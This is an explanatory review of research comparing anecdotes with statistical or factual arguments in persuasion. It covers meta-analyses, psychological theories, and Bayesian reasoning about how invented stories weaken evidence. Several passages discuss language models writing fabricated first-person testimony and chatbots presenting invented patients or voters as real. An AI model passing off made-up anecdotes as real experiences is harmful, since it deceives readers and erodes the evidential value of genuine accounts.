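# Personal stories versus facts in persuasion, and what AI-written anecdotes change

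## What is being compared, and how persuasion is measured

Researchers in psychology and communication science have run experiments for more than forty years on whether a story about one person changes more minds than figures about many people. In most of these experiments, people read a short text and then give their opinions. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write either kind of message in seconds, including first-person accounts of events that never happened.

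Take the claim that a town should lower the speed limit on its residential streets from 30 to 20 miles an hour. A parent might argue for it like this:

> Last spring my son Daniel ran into our road after a ball. The driver was doing thirty and could not stop. Daniel broke his hip and spent eleven weeks in hospital, and he still will not cross a street without holding my hand. At twenty, the driver would have stopped in time. Our town should lower the limit on residential streets.

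Another resident might argue like this:

> A study of 40 towns compared the three years before and after each lowered its limit on residential streets from thirty to twenty. Injuries to pedestrians fell by 22%, and injuries to children by 27%. Thirty-four of the 40 towns recorded a fall. Average journey times rose by less than a minute. Our town should lower the limit on residential streets.

Both messages are inventions for illustration, figures included.

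The parent's message is an **anecdote**, a short account of one case, told as something that happened to the speaker or to a named or described person. An anecdote that backs up a claim is a form of **narrative evidence**, which is support in the form of a story or example with a character and events. Researchers disagree about how much story a text needs to qualify. *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence* (Allen, Bruflat and colleagues, 2000) accepts any example or story offered in support of a conclusion. Its example is Joan, a straight-A pupil who starts using crack cocaine and is in jail within a year. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (Freeman, Tanase and colleagues, 2024) requires a character, an order in time and a chain of cause and effect. The story of Daniel's accident meets both definitions.

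The second message uses **statistical evidence**, figures that summarise many cases. A **factual argument** is broader and includes any message built from checkable claims, whether or not they are numbers. *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence* (Hoeken, 2001) describes an experiment in which readers saw a newspaper article about a Dutch mayor who predicted that a new cultural centre would turn a profit within four years. In one version the mayor cited a single successful centre in Groningen, and in another he cited a study of 27 centres. A third version gave reasons, such as that a popular cinema nearby had burnt down and that the town's well-off, well-educated population was growing. Anyone could check those reasons, though they don't summarise many cases. A language model told to argue from facts can use such reasons as freely as percentages, so an experiment on such a model tests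 factual argument and not just statistics.

All these definitions are based on what is in the text. O'Keefe, a communication scholar, argues that definitions should always be, and should never depend on a message's effects. If "anecdote" meant a text that persuades its readers, no experiment could find an unpersuasive anecdote.

### What a fair test has to match

The two speed-limit messages are each 60 words long and end with the same sentence, but they differ in much more than the type of evidence. The parent's message is easier to picture and more upsetting. The other message makes five claims that a reader could look up, while a stranger could check almost nothing about Daniel without a police report. Only the other message mentions a drawback of the lower limit, which is longer journeys. If readers of one message supported the lower limit more, any of these differences could be the reason.

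Differences in vividness have caused the most trouble in these comparisons. Hoeken reports that Baesler and Burgoon found 19 experiments comparing anecdotes with statistics. Anecdotes were more persuasive in 13 and statistics in two. But the anecdotes were usually more vivid, so in their 1994 experiment, *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change*, they wrote a vivid and a dull version of each type. Statistics were then more persuasive. Hoeken got the same result with arguments of exactly six sentences and 75 words, which readers rated as equally vivid. On a seven-point scale, acceptance of a mayor's prediction averaged 4.17 after a study of 27 centres and 3.67 after an example from Groningen. But the experiment compared a good sample with a deliberately poor analogy, because Groningen is much larger than the town in the article, has a university and lies in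 another part of the country.

It is hard to match a story with a list of facts, even when researchers try to. Freeman and colleagues gave 1,309 people in the UK the same facts about a fictional drug, either as bullet points or as a story about a writer looking for information on behalf of a sick friend. The texts were about equal in length and reading difficulty, and the researchers kept strong emotion out of both. People who read the story were still less supportive of licensing the drug. The researchers suspect an accidental difference in wording. The bullet points mentioned a "significant difference in the risk of blindness", while the story more plainly listed blindness among the serious side effects. But their memory test doesn't fit this explanation well, because more people who read the story than the bullet points (34.4% against 27.5%) wrongly recalled that nobody had reported blindness.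 The story may instead have made the risks feel more real.

A message can also gain or lose force through the impression it gives of the speaker. In *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, Clark, Green and Simons (2019) had 235 students read advice about a bank from a man called Dave. The students rated Dave slightly warmer when he told of a friend's good experience with a mortgage than when he cited interest rates and customer satisfaction (3.80 against 3.70 on a five-point scale), but they also rated him less competent (3.38 against 3.65).

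One matched pair is not enough either, because any single story may be unusually good or bad. Baesler (1997), in *Persuasive Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence*, tested three topics with messages that readers found equally vivid and credible, and the results differed by topic. On crime, both types moved readers strongly towards the message, with statistics moving them a little further. On birth control, the story backfired, lowering its readers' average agreement from 3.74 to 2.58 on a nine-point scale, while the readers of statistics barely moved. Allen and colleagues wrote 15 messages, each in four versions of about equal length: with a story, with statistics, with both and with neither.

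Strict matching can remove a story's vividness and feeling, and what remains may not be what people have in mind when they ask about the power of stories. A campaigner who tells a story normally uses those qualities too. Looser experiments come closer to measuring what a storyteller gains in practice, but they can't identify the source of that gain because, unlike matched experiments, they don't isolate the evidence type.

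### Three kinds of AI-written anecdote

A language model has no son, so if one wrote the parent's message, the text could be any of three things, and the wording might be the same in all three.

The story is **fabricated testimony** if the model made up the accident and the reader takes it for a real parent's experience. It is a **retelling** if a real parent described a real accident and the model put it into words. Retelling also happens during conversations. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of people debating with a chatbot, some of the chatbot's replies used stories that the users had told. The story is **labelled fiction** if the reader knows that Daniel is a character. Fiction can also persuade. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016), which pools earlier experiments, reports mixed results on whether it matters that a story is fictional.

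**Disclosure** means telling readers that a message, or their partner in a conversation, is AI. It is separate from whether a story is true. A model can retell a true story without disclosure, and a chatbot known to be one can still present an invented patient or voter as real. An experiment that shows readers an AI-written anecdote under a human name therefore can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the human name, unless another group sees the same text with its origin disclosed.

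### What counts as being persuaded

Either speed-limit message might convince a reader that lower limits prevent injuries. That is a change in **belief**, or what someone holds to be true. An **attitude** is how favourably someone judges something, here the lower limit. An **intention** is what someone says they will do, such as sign a petition, and **behaviour** is what they actually do.

Which message is more persuasive can depend on which of these outcomes researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), another pooled analysis, found that statistics had a stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, and stories on intentions. But O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, treat the outcomes as interchangeable, arguing that comparisons between messages give about the same result on average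 whichever outcome researchers use. This does not mean that people act on their stated intentions. A review by Hoeken (2019) found that a change in intentions does not automatically bring a similar-sized change in behaviour.

**Respect for the speaker** is a separate outcome from opinion change. Someone who still opposes the lower limit may come away thinking the parent is reasonable, which can be valuable in a political quarrel. The findings depend on which questions are asked. Allen and colleagues tested four versions of a message on 1,270 students and found no difference in the writer's credibility. But their scale combined answers about knowledge and sincerity. If stories raise one and lower the other, as Clark and colleagues found for warmth and competence, the two effects may have cancelled out.

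Asking people which argument they found convincing is no substitute for these measures. Hoeken's readers rated the mayor's list of reasons about as strong as the study of 27 centres, but the list did not lead to more acceptance than the Groningen example. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, people rated personal stories as the chatbot's most persuasive strategy, but changes of stance most often went with a different strategy, questions about sources.

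Most experiments measure opinion straight after reading, so they can't show whether any early lead for a story lasts. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, describe three possibilities. The lead could stay the same, if the effects of both messages fade together. It could shrink, because absorbed readers think less about the arguments and so have less to remember. Or it could grow, if people keep thinking about the story. Baesler and Burgoon took measurements up to a week later. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, followed up with people a month after they had talked about politics with an AI model, and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

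In that study people talked with the model instead of reading a fixed text, for nine minutes and seven turns on average. An experimenter can give two written messages the same number of words and claims, but can't fix these in advance for a conversation, because the model answers whatever objections come up. So Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the model's instructions, such as to tell stories or to supply information, then counted the checkable claims it had made.

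### How to read an effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common measure. One is the correlation *r* between the type of message and the outcome, where 0 means that the two types persuade equally. Another is *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of opinion within a group. For groups of equal size,

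*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²).

Allen and colleagues report that a 1997 pooled analysis found statistics more persuasive than stories, with *r* = 0.074. This converts to *d* = 0.148 / 0.997, or about 0.15. A later and larger analysis found *r* = 0.016, or a *d* of about 0.03.

An effect size *d* can be expressed as the probability that a random reader of the stronger message ends up more persuaded than a random reader of the weaker one. If opinions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, this probability is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. (The √2 is there because the difference between two random people's scores varies more than a single person's score.) The probability is about 54% for *d* = 0.15 and about 51% for *d* = 0.03, compared with 50% when the two messages are equally persuasive.

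Across the 30 choices of message design that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, the median effect was *r* = 0.10. This equals a *d* of 0.20, or odds of about 56%, and they compare it to three points on an IQ scale. An experiment needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, but the median study among the 1,149 they reviewed had 161. Many single experiments on stories and statistics were therefore too small to be conclusive. Results also varied enough that, for 28 of the 30 choices, the range expected from a new study included effects in either direction.

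Experiments with AI more often report **percentage points**. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the effect is the difference in average opinion between two groups. In the drug experiment by Freeman and colleagues, average support for a licence was 63.1 after the bullet points and 58.4 after the story, a gap of 4.7 points. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation, about 26, gives a *d* of 0.18.

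Any such number depends on the comparison group. The *r* values above all compare one message with another, so a value near zero means that the two work about equally well, even if neither works much at all. Braddock and Dillard compared people who had been exposed to a story with people who had not, and found a correlation with beliefs of 0.17, but this doesn't show whether figures would have done better. Hackenburg and colleagues made both kinds of comparison. A conversation with OpenAI's model GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10 points relative to people nobody had tried to persuade, but by only 2.9 points relative to people who had read a 200-word message by the same model.

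## Theories of why a story might persuade more, or less, than figures

Psychologists have several explanations for why the story of Daniel's accident might persuade a reader more than the study of 40 towns. Readers may be too absorbed in the story to argue with it, or may imagine the road from the parent's point of view. They may find the story easier to follow, or remember it the next time they think about traffic. A rival view is that people are persuaded by whoever gives them more relevant information, in which case the study should usually be more persuasive.

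### Absorption and counterarguing

The best-known explanation is **narrative transportation**, or absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes it as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on the story's events. The paper suggests three ways it could change beliefs. Absorbed readers may do less **counterarguing**, or thinking of objections to a message as they take it in. The story may feel like something they lived through, and direct experience shapes attitudes strongly. They may also grow fond of a character, whose views then carry more weight.

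Someone reading about the 40 towns might wonder whether they were typical, but someone picturing Daniel in the road may never ask whether a car doing twenty would have hit him too. Oschatz and Marker add that people tend to resist when they notice an attempt to change their minds, and a reader caught up in a story may not notice one.

Green and Brock measured absorption with a 15-item questionnaire that asked, for example, whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered. In three experiments, students read a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed gave answers closer to what the story implied, such as that stabbings are common. In one experiment, students also circled any passage that seemed false, and those who were more absorbed circled fewer.

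These results don't prove that absorption changed anyone's mind, because researchers can randomly assign who reads a story, but not who becomes absorbed in it. Attentive or soft-hearted people might both become absorbed in the story and agree with it, without one causing the other. Green and Brock did check whether people who already agreed were more easily absorbed. In a small study of 50 students, beliefs measured five to nine weeks earlier did not predict absorption.

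Researchers can change how absorbing a story is by rewriting it. When Green and Brock replaced the murder in their story with a clown blowing bubbles, average absorption fell from 73.9 to 62.3 on a scale from 15 to 105. But the different events could also change students' beliefs directly. Researchers can instead keep the text and change how people read it, but telling students to read as if they were going to act in the story made no reliable difference to absorption.

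A fourth experiment worked better, using a gentler story about a boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg. Some students read it normally, while others looked for words too hard for a child of about ten. Those looking for hard words were less absorbed (59.0 against 63.8) and agreed less with the story's lessons about loyalty (4.65 against 4.86 on a seven-point scale). Students who had not read the story averaged 4.50 on the same scale. However, looking for words may also have kept students from taking in the story. The gap in beliefs was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for scores on a short memory test (*p* = 0.10), but it remained significant after an adjustment based on the thoughts that students wrote down (*p* = 0.04).

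Researchers still usually measure absorption instead of randomising it. In *I, ChatGPT*, for instance, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 380 people to stories by students or by ChatGPT, then asked how absorbed they had been. Oschatz and Marker pooled seven studies that compared stories with other messages and measured some form of absorption. Stories raised absorption by 0.21 on a standardised scale, but a unit of absorption went with only 0.05 of extra persuasion. Multiplying the two gives an effect through absorption of about 0.01, while another 0.13 of the stories' advantage came by other routes. The seven studies had little statistical power, so absorption's true share could be larger, but they don't support the idea that it explains most of a story's advantage.

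The theory has also changed since Green and Brock, who thought that absorbed readers partly lose touch with facts about the real world. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, review later work in which more absorbed people thought more about themselves and the real world. Stories often call up personal memories, which strengthen the message if they match it but may make the reader critical if they contradict it. For example, a driver who once braked in time when going thirty might look for flaws in the story of Daniel.

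### Identification and ease of comprehension

A reader who **identifies** with a character loses some self-awareness and takes on that character's perspective and goals for a while. Green and Appel treat this as distinct from absorption, although the two often occur together. If identification is what persuades readers, the choice of character matters a great deal. A parent of young children should find the speed-limit story more convincing than a childless delivery driver would, even if both read it with equal attention.

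**Ease of comprehension** is a simpler explanation. Events in a story happen in order and cause one another, so readers can connect them with less effort than a list of facts. People tend to like what they can process easily and to scrutinise it less. If this is why stories persuade, a fact sheet that is equally easy to follow should be just as persuasive.

*Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand* (2021) describes an experiment that compared the two explanations. Most of the 554 students who took part heard a recording of under four minutes about caffeine overdoses. Some heard about a character who overdosed, while others heard the same dangers as a list of facts. The researchers varied whether the character was close to the students' age, and added white noise to about half of the recordings to make them harder to follow.

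Listeners found the story slightly easier, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and people who found their recording easier also tended to find it more persuasive. But overall they rated the list of facts more persuasive (5.60 against 5.38). The two versions did about equally well on the other four outcomes, including how serious and how likely an overdose seemed. The paper's title therefore overstates its results, since the stories in this experiment had no overall advantage to explain. The researchers assigned the white noise at random, so it could have provided a causal test, but they tested their explanation with the listeners' own ratings of ease.

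Identification had even less support, because listeners identified less with the character in the story than with the "students" or "workers" in the list of facts. This may be partly because the questionnaire asked about similarity, and a student can feel more similar to students in general than to one invented student who has overdosed on caffeine.

### Memorable cases and neglected base rates

Other explanations come from research on how people judge probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, argue that people often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the **availability heuristic**. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Words that start with K are easier to think of, but all five consonants are more common in third place.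 Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the consonants.

The same shortcut could make a single accident seem like a common one. Tversky and Kahneman note that seeing an overturned car raises a driver's sense of danger for a while, and that a film about an accidental nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely. If so, a story has to come to mind later to have an effect, but it doesn't have to be absorbing or even true. Experiments on memory suggest that stories are easier to recall.

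Availability matters most when people have no figures and must guess, but people may also give too little weight to figures they do have. The general frequency of an outcome is its **base rate**, and *On the Psychology of Prediction* argues that people largely ignore base rates when they have an impression of a particular case. *When and why do people act on flawed science?* recounts a classic example by Borgida and Nisbett, in which recommendations from a handful of students influenced which courses other students planned to take, while average ratings from hundreds of students did not.

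*Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* reports experiments in which people judged a new treatment after seeing strong statistics in its favour and a discouraging story about one patient. The statistics already covered outcomes like that patient's, but the story still led people to discount the figures. A second story about a patient who did well did not reliably cancel the effect. Showing the figures as arrays of icons helped people use them, though the story still had some influence.

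### People as users of information

According to the information view, readers change their minds to the extent that a message gives them new information relevant to the claim. Data from forty towns give a reader more information about speed limits than one accident does. Hoeken's experiment fits this view, because a study of 27 cultural centres persuaded readers more than the single example of Groningen. A story could still be more persuasive if it contained more of what the reader didn't know, such as what a collision at thirty does to a child. Experiments that count the factual claims in conversations with AI test this view more directly.

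Economists have worked out how a fully rational audience would treat anecdotes. In the model by Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, a sender such as a politician has *n* true anecdotes. Each one equals the true state of the world, θ, plus a random error:

*x*ᵢ = θ + εᵢ.

The sender may pass on only one anecdote. The receiver then acts, and the two would prefer somewhat different actions even if they agreed about θ. A sender with many anecdotes will choose one near the extreme, even though another is almost certainly very close to the truth.

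A rational receiver expects the sender to slant the choice of anecdote and corrects for it, so on average the sender gains nothing. Both are still worse off, because extreme anecdotes are usually a less precise guide to θ than typical ones. In some cases the receiver would even do better with a poorly informed sender who shares their preferences than with an expert who doesn't. If the sender can commit to a policy in advance, as a newspaper with a reputation might, the sender picks the most representative anecdote and the problem disappears.

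This model assumes that the sender never invents anything and that the receiver knows how many anecdotes the sender has and what the sender wants. Real readers seldom know this much, and even if they did, they might not correct for the sender's selection of anecdotes. *Beware of samples!* argues that people lack the ability to understand and control for how a sample reached them.

### Where the predictions conflict

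Several of these explanations could be true at once, and all of them are consistent with a good story persuading people more than a dull table of figures. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that should affect persuasion under one explanation but not under another.

| Change | Should weaken the story's effect | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Readers learn that the story is fiction | Information | Absorption, availability, ease |
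| Readers learn that someone searched 1,000 cases to find this one | Information | Absorption, availability, neglect of base rates |
| The character's life is very unlike the reader's | Identification | Availability, information |
| The figures become as easy to follow as the story | Ease (the story loses its lead) | Absorption, identification |

Green and Brock presented the same story to some readers as fact and to others as fiction, and found little difference in beliefs in any of their four experiments. Many readers of the murder story couldn't remember which label they had seen. Almost all readers in the iceberg experiment could, and the label still made no difference. This counts only weakly against the information view, because a real rescue is hardly better evidence about the value of loyalty than an invented one.

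Beliefs about how common stabbings are make a fairer test, because a real murder is evidence of how common such murders are. In the first experiment, among readers who remembered the label, those who knew the story was fiction thought stabbings were more common than did those who took it for news. This odd result did not recur in a larger experiment.

Another test is to add a story to a set of facts. If people just add up relevant information, a relevant story shouldn't make the facts less persuasive. But if readers absorbed in a story think less about arguments, good arguments may persuade them less. *Strategic Storytelling* reports that adding a story can strengthen or weaken the effect of facts, which is hard to explain if people are only adding up information.

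Opinion scores alone can't show whether a story worked by suppressing objections, so researchers also need a record of the objections. They usually ask readers to list their thoughts, then count those for and against the message. Green and Brock found that this failed with stories because readers wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither, so they asked students to circle passages that rang false. Testing for availability requires a different measure, an estimate of how often something happens. If availability is at work, readers who recall Daniel more readily should give higher estimates of child accidents, even if their views on speed limits stay the same.

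### How much one case should count

None of these psychological explanations settles how much a story *ought* to persuade. Suppose a new drug harms either 1% or 10% of the people who take it, and that the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the 10% figure after some piece of evidence, *E*, are

new odds = old odds × *P*(*E* if 10%) / *P*(*E* if 1%).

The old odds are 1 to 1, so the new odds depend only on how much more likely the evidence would be if the drug harmed 10% of users.

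| Evidence | Probability if 10% | Probability if 1% | New probability of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, picked at random, suffered harm | 0.10 | 0.01 | 91% |
| A search of 1,000 users turned up someone with harm | almost 1 | 0.99996 | 50% |
| Someone who would have done so anyway invented a user with harm | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| In a random sample of 1,000 users, 12 suffered harm | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.095 | almost 0 |

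Suppose a drug harms either 1% or 10% of users, and both rates are equally likely. If a user picked at random turns out to have been harmed, the probability that the rate is 10% rises to 10/11, or about 91%, because such a case is ten times as likely at the higher rate. But suppose a campaigner searches 1,000 users for a victim. Even if the drug harms only 1%, the chance that all 1,000 escaped harm is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The campaigner will almost certainly find a victim at either rate, so finding one is almost no evidence of which rate is right. An invented victim is no evidence at all, because the inventor doesn't need to find a real one.

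The random sample of 1,000 users nearly settles the question. A drug that harms 1% of users would harm about 10 of them, and one that harms 10% would harm about 100. Twelve were harmed, which is so much more likely at the 1% rate that it would easily outweigh the single random case.

A reader might see the same words in each of the first three rows of the table, perhaps "I took this drug and it put me in hospital". Their value as evidence about the harm rate depends on how the story reached the reader, which the words don't reveal. A patient whom a doctor meets by chance is much better evidence than one found through a lawyer's advertisement. It is a mistake to believe every such story or to dismiss them all as anecdotes.

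An anecdote's value as evidence also depends on the question. One real case of harm caused by the drug disproves the claim that it never harms anyone, even if someone had to search for that case, because no search could have found one if the drug were harmless. An invented case proves nothing here either.

Anecdotes can also convey what an outcome is like. Readers can't learn from a 22% fall in injuries what eleven weeks in hospital do to a child, and they need to know that to decide how much inconvenience a safer road is worth. Even fiction can convey this if it is true to life. A language model's account of an injury may also be true to life, but readers can't know that without comparing it with accounts from people who were injured.

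### Stories written to order

Readers don't usually know whether a particular story is real, so what matters to them is how many of the stories they read are made up. Suppose a website has 1,000 posts about the drug. A random group of real users wrote 900 of them and reported honestly whether they had been harmed. Someone who wants the drug banned invented the other 100, all of which report harm.

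If the drug harms 10% of users, 190 posts report harm, of which 90 are real. If it harms 1%, 109 posts report harm, of which 9 are real. A reader who opens a post at random and finds a report of harm should now put the probability of the 10% figure at 190 / (190 + 109), or about 64%, instead of 91%. With 10 inventions among the 1,000 posts, the probability would be about 85%, and with 500 it would be about 52%. A small share of inventions weakens the evidence this much because real reports of harm are rare, so the inventions can easily outnumber them.

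Reading every post about a drug would help only a reader who knew roughly how many were made up. If 190 of 1,000 posts report harm, that total fits equally well with a drug that harms 10% of users and 100 made-up reports, or a drug that harms 1% and about 182 made-up reports.

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, makes a similar argument about video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He argues that realistic fakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trust recordings partly because faking them used to be slow and expensive. The argument applies less strongly to written stories, which anyone could always make up in a few minutes. But writing hundreds of stories that seemed to come from different people used to take real effort. Language models have removed most of that effort, so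 a large number of similar stories is now weaker evidence than it was.

Fake stories also make true ones less useful as evidence. *Real Fakes* describes how fakes can interfere with knowledge even when people's beliefs are true. A reader who believes a real patient's story on a website full of invented ones is right, but may no longer have good grounds for the belief.

A story may lose value as evidence without becoming equally less persuasive. Absorption, identification, availability and ease can all help persuade a reader who mistakes an invented story for a real one. Only readers who suspect that a story is invented will discount it, and they will discount real patients' stories too. A real patient can avoid this by offering something that is still hard to fake, such as hospital records that a journalist has checked.

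## What the pooled studies show

Some experiments have found stories more persuasive than statistics and others have found the reverse, which is consistent with the theories. A **meta-analysis** combines many experiments into one average, which reduces the effect of any one unusually good story or small sample. But meta-analyses have disagreed too. Clark and colleagues report that two reviews found stories more persuasive, while a meta-analysis from the 1990s found the opposite. A later meta-analysis also found stories more persuasive, at least in health campaigns, and one from 2023 found almost no difference.

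The results disagree partly because some researchers compared stories with statistics, some with any message without a story, and some with no message at all.

### Stories against statistics

Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss's 1997 meta-analysis of 15 investigations found statistics more persuasive than stories, but later papers give different figures for the size of the lead. Allen and colleagues put it at *r* = 0.074, and Shen, Sheer and Li, in *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (2015), put it at 0.101. O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed the data, covering 16 comparisons and 1,836 people, and got only 0.044. Their 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.051 to 0.139, so the true average could slightly favour stories.

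The method of averaging may explain part of the gap. O'Keefe and Hoeken used a **random-effects** average, which allows the true effect to differ from one experiment to the next. Such an average gives experiment *i* the weight

*w*ᵢ = 1 / (*v*ᵢ + τ²),

where *v*ᵢ is the uncertainty due to sample size, roughly one divided by the number of people, and τ is the typical spread of the true effects. If τ is zero, an experiment with 1,000 people counts ten times as much as one with 100. The intervals that O'Keefe and Hoeken report imply a τ of about 0.16, and at that value the larger experiment counts only 1.3 times as much. A few large experiments that favoured statistics could therefore dominate one kind of average and hardly affect the other. Either way, the 1997 data are too thin and too varied to show that statistics generally win.

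Xu (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence*, pooled much more data, with 65 comparisons from 50 studies and 13,113 people. The average difference was *r* = 0.016, with a confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.045, which is so close to zero that its direction hardly matters. Even if the true average were 0.045, a random reader of the more persuasive type of message would be more persuaded than a random reader of the other type only about 52.5% of the time. Xu found no statistically significant difference in health studies overall or in studies of other topics. Stories did have a statistically significant advantage in one subgroup, health messages that encouraged people to prevent a disease.

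An average near zero could also hide opposite effects on different outcomes. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. It attributes this to a match between the type of evidence and the outcome. On this account, beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, as do responses to statistics, while intentions and responses to stories involve more feeling. A road safety campaign would then use figures to convince drivers that lower speeds prevent injuries, and a story like Daniel's to get them to slow down.

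Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found something similar for environmental messages. Stories raised people's sense of risk and their intentions to act, whereas the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on other features of the message. For example, statistics had a larger effect on attitudes when they concerned the local area. These results may not show that stories work better than statistics, since a story can raise intentions without raising them more than statistics would.

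### Stories against any other message

Shen and colleagues pooled 25 studies of health stories, with 34 comparisons and 9,330 people. Each comparison tested a story against a health message that did not tell one. That message could be statistics, a list of reasons or a leaflet of general advice. Stories were slightly more persuasive, with an *r* of 0.063, or a *d* of about 0.13. Their advantage was 0.060 for attitudes, 0.044 for intentions and 0.094 for behaviour, although only seven comparisons measured behaviour, and most of those used video or stories tailored to the audience.

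Oschatz and Marker also compared stories with messages of any other kind, but included only studies that questioned people at least twice. They found 14, 12 of them about health. Stories were more persuasive by *d* = 0.14 immediately after people read or watched them, and by 0.16 at follow-ups between one day and six months later. The two figures did not differ significantly, so Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage persists.

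One of their results makes this less certain. The lead was 0.002 smaller for each extra day before follow-up, which they describe as close to zero. But over two months that adds up to 0.12, or most of the lead. Studies with late follow-ups may have differed in other ways, so the slope doesn't prove that the lead fades, but it remains unclear whether much of it is left after half a year.

### Why the verdicts differ

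The choice of comparison matters most. When the alternative was no relevant message, Braddock and Dillard found correlations of 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour. These are about two to four times the figures that Shen and colleagues found when the other group also got a message. For attitudes, the correlations convert to a *d* of 0.39 against no relevant message and 0.12 against another message. If the two sets of studies were otherwise alike, a message without a story would have about two-thirds of a story's effect on attitudes. This is only a rough guide because the studies differed in topic.

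Research on correcting false beliefs has the same problem. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of that research, notes that studies reporting good results for story-based corrections often compared them with no correction at all. A reader could easily credit the story with an effect that a plain correction would also have had.

The comparison message may also explain why stories were more persuasive on average in the analysis by Shen and colleagues but hardly differed from statistics in Xu's. Good statistics are probably more persuasive than the average health leaflet. But the two analyses also covered different topics and studies, so the gap between their averages can't be attributed to the comparison message alone.

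The outcome measured accounts for some of the disagreement. Oschatz and Marker found no detectable advantage for stories on beliefs straight after exposure (*d* = 0.02), but advantages of 0.17 on attitudes and 0.16 on intentions. This agrees with *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* on beliefs and intentions, but not on attitudes, where that analysis found statistics more persuasive. Other analyses give weaker support to the idea that stories suit intentions because both involve feeling. Shen and colleagues found that the advantage on intentions was the smallest of the three, and Choi and colleagues found that stories raised people's sense of risk, which is at least partly a belief about how likely or serious something is.

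Comparing the analyses casts doubt on the **medium** and the **setting** as explanations. Shen and colleagues suggest that sound and film suit stories because they stir emotion, while print suits reasoned argument. Oschatz and Marker found the reverse pattern. The table gives the average lead for stories in each analysis as a *d*, using the immediate results from Oschatz and Marker.

| | Shen and colleagues | Oschatz and Marker |
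|---|---|---|
| Print | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Audio or video | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Field experiments | 0.23 | 0.12 |

None of the differences within either analysis is statistically significant, so the opposite patterns may be due to chance. If only one of these papers had existed, a campaigner might have taken its pattern as advice.

There is a little more evidence that **length** matters. The printed stories that Shen and colleagues pooled ran from 73 to 1,212 words. Those of 400 words or more had an average lead of *r* = 0.071, and shorter ones had almost none (0.007). Across the 22 comparisons with printed stories, length and lead correlated at 0.41. Shen and colleagues call this significant, but an ordinary two-sided test gives a *p* of about 0.06. Choi and colleagues also found that longer environmental messages had more effect on behavioural outcomes.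 If length does matter, personal anecdotes in social media posts are at a disadvantage, because they are usually much shorter than 400 words.

Shen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the 1997 result partly because of when the studies were done. Many new experiments had appeared since then, and better technology may have helped researchers produce better stories. But Xu's analysis came later and found almost no difference, so stories have not simply improved over time.

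**Publication bias**, the tendency of journals to publish striking results over dull ones, could distort these averages. If researchers expect stories to persuade better than facts, the missing studies will mostly be those in which stories didn't, and the average will make stories look more persuasive than they are. If journals favor clear results in either direction, the average may stay about right while the results look more varied than they are. Oschatz and Marker found no sign of bias in their follow-up results (*p* = 0.30), but a test on only 14 studies could easily miss a moderate bias.

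### Does emotional engagement reconcile the results?

In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 papers and proposed one explanation for the mixed findings. They found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when an issue involved a severe threat, concerned health or affected the person deciding. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild, the issue was not about health or it affected someone else. They attribute this pattern to emotional engagement. They argue that people who feel anxious or vulnerable rely on a vivid case, while calmer people weigh the figures.

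In *UTA study*, a university news article (Booth, 2020), Ritesh Saini, one of the researchers, says that people make more fact-based decisions when choosing for others than for themselves. Traci Freling gives the rush to buy toilet paper early in the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of anxious people ignoring facts. The example is weak, because shoppers who could see the shelves emptying had a factual reason to stock up.

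If emotional engagement explains the pattern, stories should persuade more than statistics in health studies generally. Xu's analysis tested this directly and found no significant difference between the two on health topics. Shen and colleagues did find an advantage for stories in health, but they compared stories with messages of every other kind, not only statistics, so their result does not clearly support Freling and colleagues.

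Results within health only partly fit the idea that stories work better when the threat is severe. Shen and colleagues found that stories had an advantage of 0.091 in messages about detecting disease, such as cancer screening, and 0.075 in messages about preventing it. In messages about quitting smoking or drinking, the difference was −0.008, even though lung cancer is a severe threat. Shen and colleagues suggest that addiction is hard to change with any message, which would leave little difference between stories and facts. The result for quitting is also based on only five comparisons.

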